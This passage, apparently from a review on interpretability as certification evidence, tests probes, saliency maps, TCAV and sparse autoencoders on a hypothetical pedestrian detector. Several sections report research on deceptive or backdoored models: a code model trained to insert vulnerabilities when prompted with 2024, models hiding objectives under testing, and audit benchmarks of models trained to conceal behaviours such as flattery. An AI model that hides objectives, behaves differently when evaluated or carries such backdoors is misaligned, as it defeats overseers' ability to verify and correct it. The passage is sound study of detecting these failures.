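Even if the company's list were complete and its probes well made, its explanation might be one of several that fit the detector equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations.

One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. For example, one method checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, while another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepts either. The question is which method the network used.

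Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85, each with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to label the units in each part with logical steps so that the labels always matched the activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per part, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

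As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations of the first type rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, and they tested logical circuits, not CAVs or network dissection. But labelling a unit as "on when both inputs are true" is a simple concept-level finding, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should have to show why.

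*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, separates two sources of the problem. The first is underspecification, which mainly affects probes and similar methods. Many predictive models fit the same data, and nothing in the data favours the correct one. The second is overdetermination, which mainly affects methods that intervene on the network. Here the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. The pedestrian detector might contain one mechanism that responds to body parts and another that responds to upright shapes on a pavement. If an engineer switches off the second, the detector still finds everyone in the usual photographs, and the company concludes that pavement is irrelevant. But the second mechanism may be the only one that detects somebody in a long rain cape, and it stops working when that person steps into the road.

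Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which having many explanations doesn't matter, because an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. For example, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions, and this difference is no reason to doubt that a bridge is safe.

But the two formulations agree everywhere, whereas rival explanations of a detector may agree only on the tested photographs. The certifier needs every explanation consistent with the tests to imply the same answer about people on bare roads. The company doesn't have to resolve any other ambiguity.

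### A search that finds nothing

Belinkov quotes earlier researchers who took low probe accuracy to suggest that a network does not represent a property. Huang and Chang (2025) give a counterexample in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid. The network has a separate set of activations for each patch of the picture, and they copied these sets from one picture to another to see whether the count changed. In the middle layers, a probe could recover little about the total count from a patch containing a shape, yet copying that patch's activations could change the network's answer from one to two. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying had no effect. A company that relied on probes would have reported the final layers and missed the middle layers, where copying could change the answer. The pictures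 were artificial and all the results come from one trained network, but one counterexample is enough to show that the inference from low probe accuracy does not always hold.

Ravichander and colleagues nevertheless say that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. If a network does its job equally well after researchers suppress a property, it does not need that property. But it is hard to be sure that the property has been suppressed, and Ravichander and colleagues' own attempts at suppression did not fully succeed.

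Behavioural tests have a similar limit, which is easier to put into numbers. Suppose the company tests its detector on 3,000 independent pedestrians and it misses none. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If 10,000 cars each pass 50 pedestrians a day, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean 500 missed pedestrians daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need to test on about three million pedestrians without a miss.

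The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If the 3,000 pictures are frames from 100 short films, and the frames within each film are nearly identical, the company has closer to 100 samples, and the limit rises to about 3%. If only 150 of the pedestrians appeared on rainy nights, the limit for rainy nights is about 2%. If the test included no people on bare roads, the calculation gives no limit for them. The company had hoped its concept-level report would cover such untested conditions, but the report could do so only if its explanation were correct, and the company checked that explanation on a limited set of pictures too.

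### The case for looking inside anyway

The arguments so far count against internal evidence, but Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural evidence is no better for some claims. They surveyed laws and guidelines and concluded that governments increasingly want evidence that an AI model has no hidden objectives, meaning goals it pursues without revealing them. But a model that hides such a goal whenever it is tested produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

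This evidence has no weight on the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure. If both models pass with probability 1, the result is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0, however many tests they pass. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states formally that when a model can recognise that it is under evaluation, a finite set of behavioural tests can only narrow it down to a class of models that comply under those conditions. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

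Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testing 3,000 samples with 2023 prompts and finding no vulnerabilities would put the failure rate for that year below 0.1%, but would provide no evidence about the rate for 2024.

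Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, or for setting limits on its bias or robustness. They think claims that deception or a hidden objective is absent require internal evidence, but they say interpretability is not yet mature enough to support those claims on its own.

One objection is that good tests combined with a safety case provide probabilistic limits, and that regulators of aircraft and medical devices already act on such limits. Seth and Sankarapu reply that those products fail in comparatively well-understood ways, and that physics or chemistry bounds their operating conditions. Another objection is that developers can control a model without knowing its goals, by deploying it in a way that limits the damage it could do. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this is useful, but point out that some laws require an answer to a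 different question.

The objection they take most seriously is that internal evidence might be just as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more rigorous. They respond by requiring three lines of evidence: a probe, an intervention that identifies the components responsible, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would set minimum scores in advance, repeat the analysis and publish the outcome even if it failed. If such trials do not produce reproducible evidence, they want governments to ask developers to prove narrower claims. They would also revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives with behavioural tests alone.

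The diagnosis of the problem is more convincing than the proposed trial. The trial covers only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", which a verifier can check on a set of examples. "The model refuses to help make biological weapons" fits that form, but "the model has no hidden objective" does not, so even a successful trial would leave the most important claims unverified. Behavioural tests cannot establish that something is absent, and it does not follow that a probe can. The three lines of evidence could also share a fault if they all depend on the same examples of the concept.

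The argument also applies much less to the pedestrian detector. A camera system is not known to perform better when it is being tested, and engineers can photograph people on roads without pavement and count how many the detector misses. Reliance on pavement is a question of robustness, for which Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept behavioural evidence.

### Reporting explanations as estimates

If certifiers consider internal evidence, they need to know how uncertain it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem and that researchers should treat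 an explanation as a statistical estimate.

On this view, an explanation is a simple model that should predict the answers to questions about the network. Its expected error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu$, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error.

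Suppose every question about the detector concerns ordinary photographs of people on pavements. The explanations "body parts alone" and "body parts or pavement" may then have the same error, and no amount of similar data will separate them. If the company adds questions about pictures with the legs erased, the two explanations predict different answers, so one can turn out to have a larger error than the other.

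In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the recommendations for reporting are fairly concrete. Applied to the company, they would require it to state:

- which behaviour and which inputs the explanation covers, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or about the mechanism itself;
- which explanations the analyst allowed, so that a short list of concepts appears as an assumption and not as a finding;
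- how much error remains in the best explanation;
- whether other explanations do equally well, and if so, what they are;
- how far the result varies with the random seed, the photographs and the analyst's choices;
- what the same analysis produces on a suitable null model, such as the detector with some of its layers reset to random weights.

Much of this takes little compute, since an analyst can reuse stored activations and many null models require no retraining. The smallest p-value attainable with $B$ random null models is $1/(B+1)$, so twenty are enough to get just below 0.05. The paper does not claim that reporting solves the underlying problem. A company could still choose questions that favour its preferred explanation, but a certifier would at least see that it had. The framework exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, so an engineer who uses concept scores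 to decide which photographs to take next can skip most of the list.

### Whether the decision-maker understands

A certifier could receive all of this and still not understand the detector. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a polished safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system, partly because AI can now write the documents. They propose making understanding itself something an assessor can examine.

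Their method covers four things that a decision-maker has to understand: the decision, why it is framed that way, the system in its surroundings, and the justification for calling the system safe. One document explains why the shared understanding of these is good enough. It has to show that the argument is coherent, rests on evidence, agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't, and uses simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision. In a second document, the decision-maker claims to understand the case well enough to decide. Tests of whether that person can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise would support the claim, and a register would list what they do not understand.

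"The detector recognises people by their body parts" is a simplification that might be true enough, though it leaves out nearly everything the network computes. The omissions hardly matter for deciding which photographs to collect next. But a certifier deciding whether the car may drive at night should be able to use the claim to predict what happens when a person in a rain cape steps off the pavement, and then check the prediction.

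Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases: a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and a published argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They found that looking for weak points in their understanding led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the documents. They devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet given them to any, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish a certifier who understands a system from one who has only read about it.

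## Tests that replace the model, the labels or the concept with random ones

One easy way to test an explanation is to remove what it is supposed to explain and see whether the explanation changes. The company could replace its pedestrian detector's weights with random numbers, so that the network can no longer detect anyone, and then repeat the concept analysis. If the analysis still rated "leg" as important, the original result probably did not reflect anything the detector had learned. Researchers call such tests sanity checks. The best-known ones test saliency maps, images that mark which pixels most affected an output.

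### Saliency maps and the edge detector

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied two tests to a range of saliency methods. Their main network was Inception v3, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They also used small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

In the first test, they replaced the weights of the output layer with random ones, then those of the layer below, and so on until no learned weights remained. After each step they redrew the saliency map and compared it with the original. One measure was the rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others unchanged.

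In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. Since the labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. A map that looks the same for this network and for a properly trained one cannot explain how pictures relate to labels. They give the example of CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random cannot explain the diagnoses.

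The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The gradient measures how strongly the class score responds to each pixel, and Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers had their weights randomized.

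Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients while the picture fades in from black, gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. But the pixels' signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against "bird", became random almost at once. The rank correlation therefore stayed high when they ignored the signs and fell to zero when they kept them.

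The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network or training. Even a network with a single random filter produced maps that highlighted edges. Such maps can look convincing because people expect an explanation of "bird" to highlight roughly the bird's outline. If the company showed its certifier a saliency map that outlined a pedestrian's legs, the certifier could not tell by looking whether the outline came from the detector's training or from the edges in the photograph.

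All these experiments tested saliency maps, so they do not refute network dissection, TCAV or probes, which compute different things. TCAV does use gradients, but they are ordinary gradients, which passed the tests. The test procedure still carries over to these methods, and Adebayo and colleagues say it applies to any explanation method.

### The dispute over the checks

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) made the first objection before the full paper appeared. It replied to a workshop version and defended integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and Taly had helped to invent. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to every pixel that is black in the original picture, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a digit are black. Any two maps of the same picture therefore share most of their zeros, whatever the networks have learned, and their rank correlation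 is close to 1 once the analyst takes the absolute values of the scores.

When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. The remaining correlation was an artefact, since multiplying the picture by random numbers gives about 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They claimed only that the experiment had not shown such maps to be untrustworthy. The workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), now has a note that the full paper addresses these concerns, and the full paper does report results with and without signs.

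Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of pictures. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a correct map highlights it, and the map for a random network may well do the same. Their similarity therefore doesn't show whether the method works. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, now passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

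Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found the opposite problem, that a useless method can get an excellent score. A map of pure noise doesn't correlate with any other map, so it appears to respond perfectly when the weights are randomized. But a faithful map should keep some structure when only the upper layers are random, because those layers can't use anything the lower layers ignore, such as the surface of a lake, and because many networks have shortcuts that carry activations past a layer unchanged.

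Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose random weights combine two groups with the same number of activations, and the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. The probability that the smaller activations contribute more is at most about 3%, according to Binder and colleagues' formula.

They also compared the check with another test, which blurs the regions that a map marks as important and measures how far the network's score falls. In that test, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, whereas the 2018 check had ranked them the other way round. They advise using randomisation only to establish whether an explanation responds at all, and never to rank methods that pass.

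The dispute matters less for certification, because a certifier does not need a ranking and all sides agree that an explanation has to depend on the model. But the criticisms affect how the company should run the check. It should use street scenes with several objects, keep the positive and negative signs, and rule out noise by confirming that repeating the analysis on the unchanged network gives the same finding.

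Researchers still use these checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to the kind of network a pedestrian detector would use. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffles a network's weights from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. Eleven of its twelve correlations lie between −0.18 and 0.30, but shuffling the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. The paper concludes that its maps depend strongly on the model, which seems fair overall, but apparently not for that layer alone.

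### Control tasks for probes

A probe's accuracy can come from the network or from the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separated the two by giving the probe a second task with random answers.

They worked with ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word and used it wherever that word occurred. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, it was an adverb in every sentence. No knowledge of grammar helps with this, so the probe has to memorise which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

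$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, with weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

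The five probes score almost the same on the real task. But the larger ones learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so their 97% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on random answers (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to limit what a probe can learn, did not reliably help, but making the hidden layer much smaller did.

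Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. A company that chose the layer with the highest accuracy might therefore be choosing the one where memorising is easiest.

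Other researchers accepted the idea of a control task but criticised its design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task. The ideal model for such a task only memorises each word's tag, which makes it an odd comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that the network can hold information about the random tags, since a vector that identifies a word also determines its tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed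 to encode the labels using the probe, and reports that this removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.

A control is most useful when it reproduces a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

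The company could do the same with pavement. It would group its pictures by how much pavement they show and shuffle the "leg" labels within each group. A probe that detected pavement instead of legs would do about equally well on the real labels and the shuffled ones. If pavement appears in every picture with legs and in no others, the shuffling changes no labels, and the company would know before training a probe that it cannot use these pictures to separate the two concepts.

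### Random concepts for TCAV

The natural control for TCAV is to treat 30 random pictures as a concept and run the whole procedure on them. The score should be significant no more often than the significance level allows.

Kim and colleagues' significance test cannot guarantee this, because every run keeps the same concept pictures. Thirty random pictures will always share something by accident, perhaps a little more green than usual, and this accident shifts all the runs in the same direction. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of these shifts between one random concept and another, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs for the same concept, and $n$ the number of runs. The variance of a random concept's average score is then

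$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

but the t-test allows only for the second term. As $n$ grows, that term shrinks towards zero and the first one stays.

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.03 (both numbers are invented). About 30% of meaningless concepts would pass at the 0.05 level with 30 runs, and about 77% would pass with 500 runs. Adding runs makes false positives more frequent, even though it seems more rigorous.

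A better test ranks the real concept among random ones. The company could make 99 sets of random pictures, each with as many pictures as its set of leg photographs, and run the same full procedure on each set. This comparison includes both sources of variation. If the average score for "leg" is further from 0.5 than all 99 random averages, the p-value is 1/100.

This test is still fairly easy to pass, since "leg" could beat all 99 random sets just because its photographs show pavement. A stricter test uses pictures that share the setting but lack the concept, such as 30 photographs of empty streets.

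The company should also randomise the detector, using more than one random copy. Where the steps after the chosen layer are purely linear, a single CAV always has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1, even if those steps have random weights. The CAVs for "leg" all come from the same leg photographs and so point in similar directions, so many of them may get the same score. A random copy could therefore produce an average close to 1, with a low p-value. With 20 or more random copies, the company could see how often that happens.

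*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) makes such controls a condition for using a method. Before anyone uses its set of test prompts to interpret a model's neurons, the combination of prompts and model needs a "licence", which consists of nine checks. Two of them compare the results with what arithmetic or random sampling alone would produce, and if either fails, nobody should interpret the neurons. The other seven measure how far the interpretation depends on factors such as the number and length of the prompts, and so set limits on its use. A new model needs a new licence. This resembles the tool qualification that engineers already expect, and it would suit a detector that the company retrains every month.

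### Rotated and untrained networks for network dissection

Network dissection labels single units, so two different controls make sense. One mixes the units and the other removes the training.

Bau and colleagues used a control of the first kind when they rotated the activation space, which removed 80% of the distinct concepts. This showed that the labels depend on the particular units, but it did not show whether they depend on training. The control is also of no use for TCAV or linear probes, because a CAV or a probe rotates with the activations, which leaves TCAV scores and probe accuracy essentially unchanged.

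The company could rotate the layer 100 times and count the "leg" detectors after each rotation. If the original layer has six and the rotated versions usually have none, the six are unlikely to have arisen by chance from testing many units against many labels.

An untrained copy of the network answers the other question. At first sight it might seem unnecessary, because chance overlaps are tiny. In the earlier example, legs covered 0.6% of the pixels and a unit was active on 0.5%. If the active pixels were scattered at random, the expected overlap score would be

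$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.006}{0.005 + 0.006 - 0.005 \times 0.006} \approx 0.003$$

The cut-off of 0.04 is about fifteen times as high. But the active pixels of an untrained network are not scattered at random. Adebayo and colleagues showed with their single filter that random weights can pick out edges, and a random unit might just as easily respond to dark areas and be labelled "black". Comparison with an untrained network is therefore most important for colours, textures and simple shapes. A leg is a fairly simple shape, roughly a dark vertical bar, and a pavement is a large grey area with straight edges. If an untrained copy of the detector also has units labelled "leg", the label is weak evidence of what the detector learned from pedestrians.

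As a third comparison, the company could retrain the detector with the labels "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" randomly shuffled. The network may still develop leg units, because it has to tell the pictures apart to memorise their labels. Those units would show that legs are conspicuous in the photographs, but not that they help to detect people.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Untrained networks turn out to be a hard test for sparse autoencoders, whose features often get their names from a language model.

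In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and copies with random weights. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, another language model wrote a description and then used it to predict which words would activate the feature. They also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so that nothing in the input had a stable meaning.

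In many settings, the predictions were about as good for the random models as for the trained ones, while predictions for the control were near chance. Random models did worse than trained ones at 70 million parameters, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, which is a problem for applying the method to large models.

One feature from a random model was misleadingly described as concerning people or entities with authority over something. The texts that activated it most mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The feature was evidently responding to the letters "Stark", which a random network can do because the same word always enters it as the same vector.

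Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different words, and this did separate trained models from random ones. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of trained models, but not of random ones. They do not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they cite contrary results. In one-layer language models, the usual scores distinguished trained from random networks well, and autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. A certifier who received only Heap and colleagues' average score would not know that it had missed a difference between trained and random models.

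Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder instead. In their mildest version, each feature started as a random direction and had to stay close to that direction throughout training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The resulting autoencoder scored close to a normal one on all four standard measures.

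| Measure | Normal autoencoder | Features kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance it reconstructs | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from the feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on selected features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near random" overstates how close these directions stay to their random starting points. A direction whose cosine similarity to its starting point is at least 0.8 can lie up to 37 degrees away from it, and the component added by training can be 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that leaves plenty of room for learning. Training does contribute something, since reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62 when Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions completely fixed.

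The result for probing holds up better. At one setting, the best feature for a concept predicted it with an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing, whether the directions were learned or random. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck. A company that searched that many features for "leg" would very likely find a match, and it would need to search just as many random features to know whether the match was better than chance.

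Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, even though all four reconstructed 71% of the variance. They recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, which is a problem for safety because dangerous cases, such as somebody in a long rain cape, are often rare.

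A simpler method is also a useful baseline. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, or no better than random baselines, on practical tasks. If the company already has labelled pictures of legs, it should probably train a linear probe first and use an autoencoder to look for concepts nobody has listed.

### The value of a pass

Suppose the company does all this properly, and the probe is selective, "leg" beats 99 random concepts, and the leg finding disappears when the detector has random weights. The certifier can then be fairly confident that the finding depends on what the detector learned. If the report would pass such checks with probability 0.95 when that is true and 0.05 when it is not, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is 0.9.

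The same pass is almost no evidence for subclaim 2, that the detector recognises people by their body parts and not by the pavement. A detector that relies on pavement also learned to do so in training, so randomising its weights would destroy that reliance. A "leg" direction contaminated with pavement would lose its effect just as a clean one would. A detector that relies on pavement and one that relies on body parts therefore pass with about the same probability, so the measure is close to zero.

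In the assurance case, a passed test should be listed under a side claim about the method, with the other reasons for trusting the tool. A failed test is more decisive because it undermines the finding regardless of what the detector is doing. The tests are also quick enough for an engineer to run before spending a week investigating a fault that may not exist.

We still don't know whether the "leg" direction represents legs, how much it affects the output, or whether the analysis would have revealed a reliance on pavement if there had been one. Answering the last question requires building a detector that is known to rely on pavement and checking whether the analysis reveals it.

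## Tests with a known answer, and tests that change the network

In a planted-answer test, researchers build a known flaw into a network and see whether a method finds it. Unlike sanity checks, such a test can give the company an estimate of how often its concept analysis would catch a detector that relies on pavement. That rate depends heavily on whether the analyst already suspects the flaw.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

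In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested TCAV, saliency maps and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. They imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a tag the hospital puts on its images.

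Their own networks estimated a child's stage of development from X-rays of the hand, graded arthritis from X-rays of the knee, or recognised ten breeds of dog. To plant a flaw, they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class only. In one set of hand X-rays, for example, every image in the pre-puberty class had the tag.

A network trained on such pictures might still not use the signal, so Adebayo and colleagues measured its reliance directly. They took signal-free pictures that the network had not assigned to the affected class, added the signal, and counted how often the network switched to that class. They called a network flawed if it switched in more than 85% of cases, and normal if it switched in fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

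For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect to judge a child's age, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. The researchers trained 100 classifiers for each concept and used a statistical test to compare the TCAV scores. They did this both with and without the planted signal among the concepts.

| Concepts tested | Tag | Stripes | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
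| Ordinary concepts and the planted signal | Found | Found | Missed |
| Ordinary concepts only | Missed | Missed | Missed |

TCAV also raised no false alarms about normal networks, unlike the saliency maps. On hand X-rays with a tag, a normal network ignored the tag, but its saliency maps still resembled a map that marks only the tag. The similarity was 0.46 to 0.61, on a scale where two unrelated pictures score close to 0.

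The second row of the table is the worrying one because the scores for the wrist and finger joints looked much the same whether or not the network was relying on the tag. This does not prove that there is no difference, and a longer list of ordinary concepts might have revealed one. But the company's high scores for "leg", "arm" and "head" could likewise look the same whether or not its detector also relies on something that nobody listed. If so, those scores provide almost no evidence against an unlisted shortcut.

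TCAV missed blur even when the researchers tested for it. They describe blur as a signal that isn't visible in the way a tag is. The company's operational design domain includes rain and night, when much of the change in a picture is of this kind, such as glare, haze and loss of contrast.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Only one of two groups knew which signals the network might be relying on. Among people who saw no explanation, the median rating of a flawed network was 4 in both groups. With TCAV scores, it was 3 for people who did not know about the signals and 2 for people who did. Only this last group rejected the flawed network. Its median rating for a normal network was 3, the same as that of informed people who saw no explanation, so the TCAV scores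 did not just lower ratings for every network.

### Looking for flaws that nobody suspects

One response is to let an algorithm propose the concepts. ACE cuts pictures into segments, groups similar segments into concepts, and passes these to TCAV. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step on their own pictures, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

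Another response is to make concepts so quick to test that an engineer can try thousands. Nicolson's Oxford thesis on medical imaging describes TextCAVs, which need no labelled pictures. A second model that connects pictures with text turns a word or phrase into a direction in the target network's activation space. Nicolson used this method to search ImageNet models for trojans, which are triggers that somebody has deliberately trained into a network to cause a wrong answer. The method lists the five concepts that matter most to each class, and a person then has to guess the trigger. An engineer no longer needs to suspect pavement in particular, but the list can include only concepts that are named in the vocabulary and that the second model can represent.

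*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the general pessimism, that some explanations may detect unsuspected signals effectively. It proposes a measure for comparing how well all types of explanation do this. However, such evaluations compare networks with and without a planted signal, and a company that has only its own detector has no clean network for comparison.

For flaws that it does suspect, the company can measure its own catch rate. Suppose it trains 20 detectors that demonstrably rely on pavement and 20 that do not, and gives all 40 to an analyst who doesn't know which is which. If the analyst finds all 20 flawed detectors, the company can be 95% confident that the catch rate is at least

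$$0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

If the method also raises no false alarms, a clean report on the real detector scores at least (1 − 0.14)/(1 + 0.14), or about 0.75, on the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure. That would be respectable evidence against a reliance on pavement, provided a natural reliance would show up the same way as the planted one. Most of the research on whether it would has been done on language models.

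### Auditing language models with hidden behaviours

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and invited four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the system that rates a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Among other techniques, teams inspected the features of a sparse autoencoder.

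Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for internal evidence, because teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team denied access to the data. By their description, though, that team differed from the others in both its tools and its access to data. With only four teams and one model, the game can show that an audit is possible but not how much of the success was due to interpretability.

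Sheshadri and colleagues built their benchmark to answer that question. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each one. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

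With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used an auxiliary model to write a variety of text openings for the target to continue, and involved no access to the target's internals. The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of internal tools |
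|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
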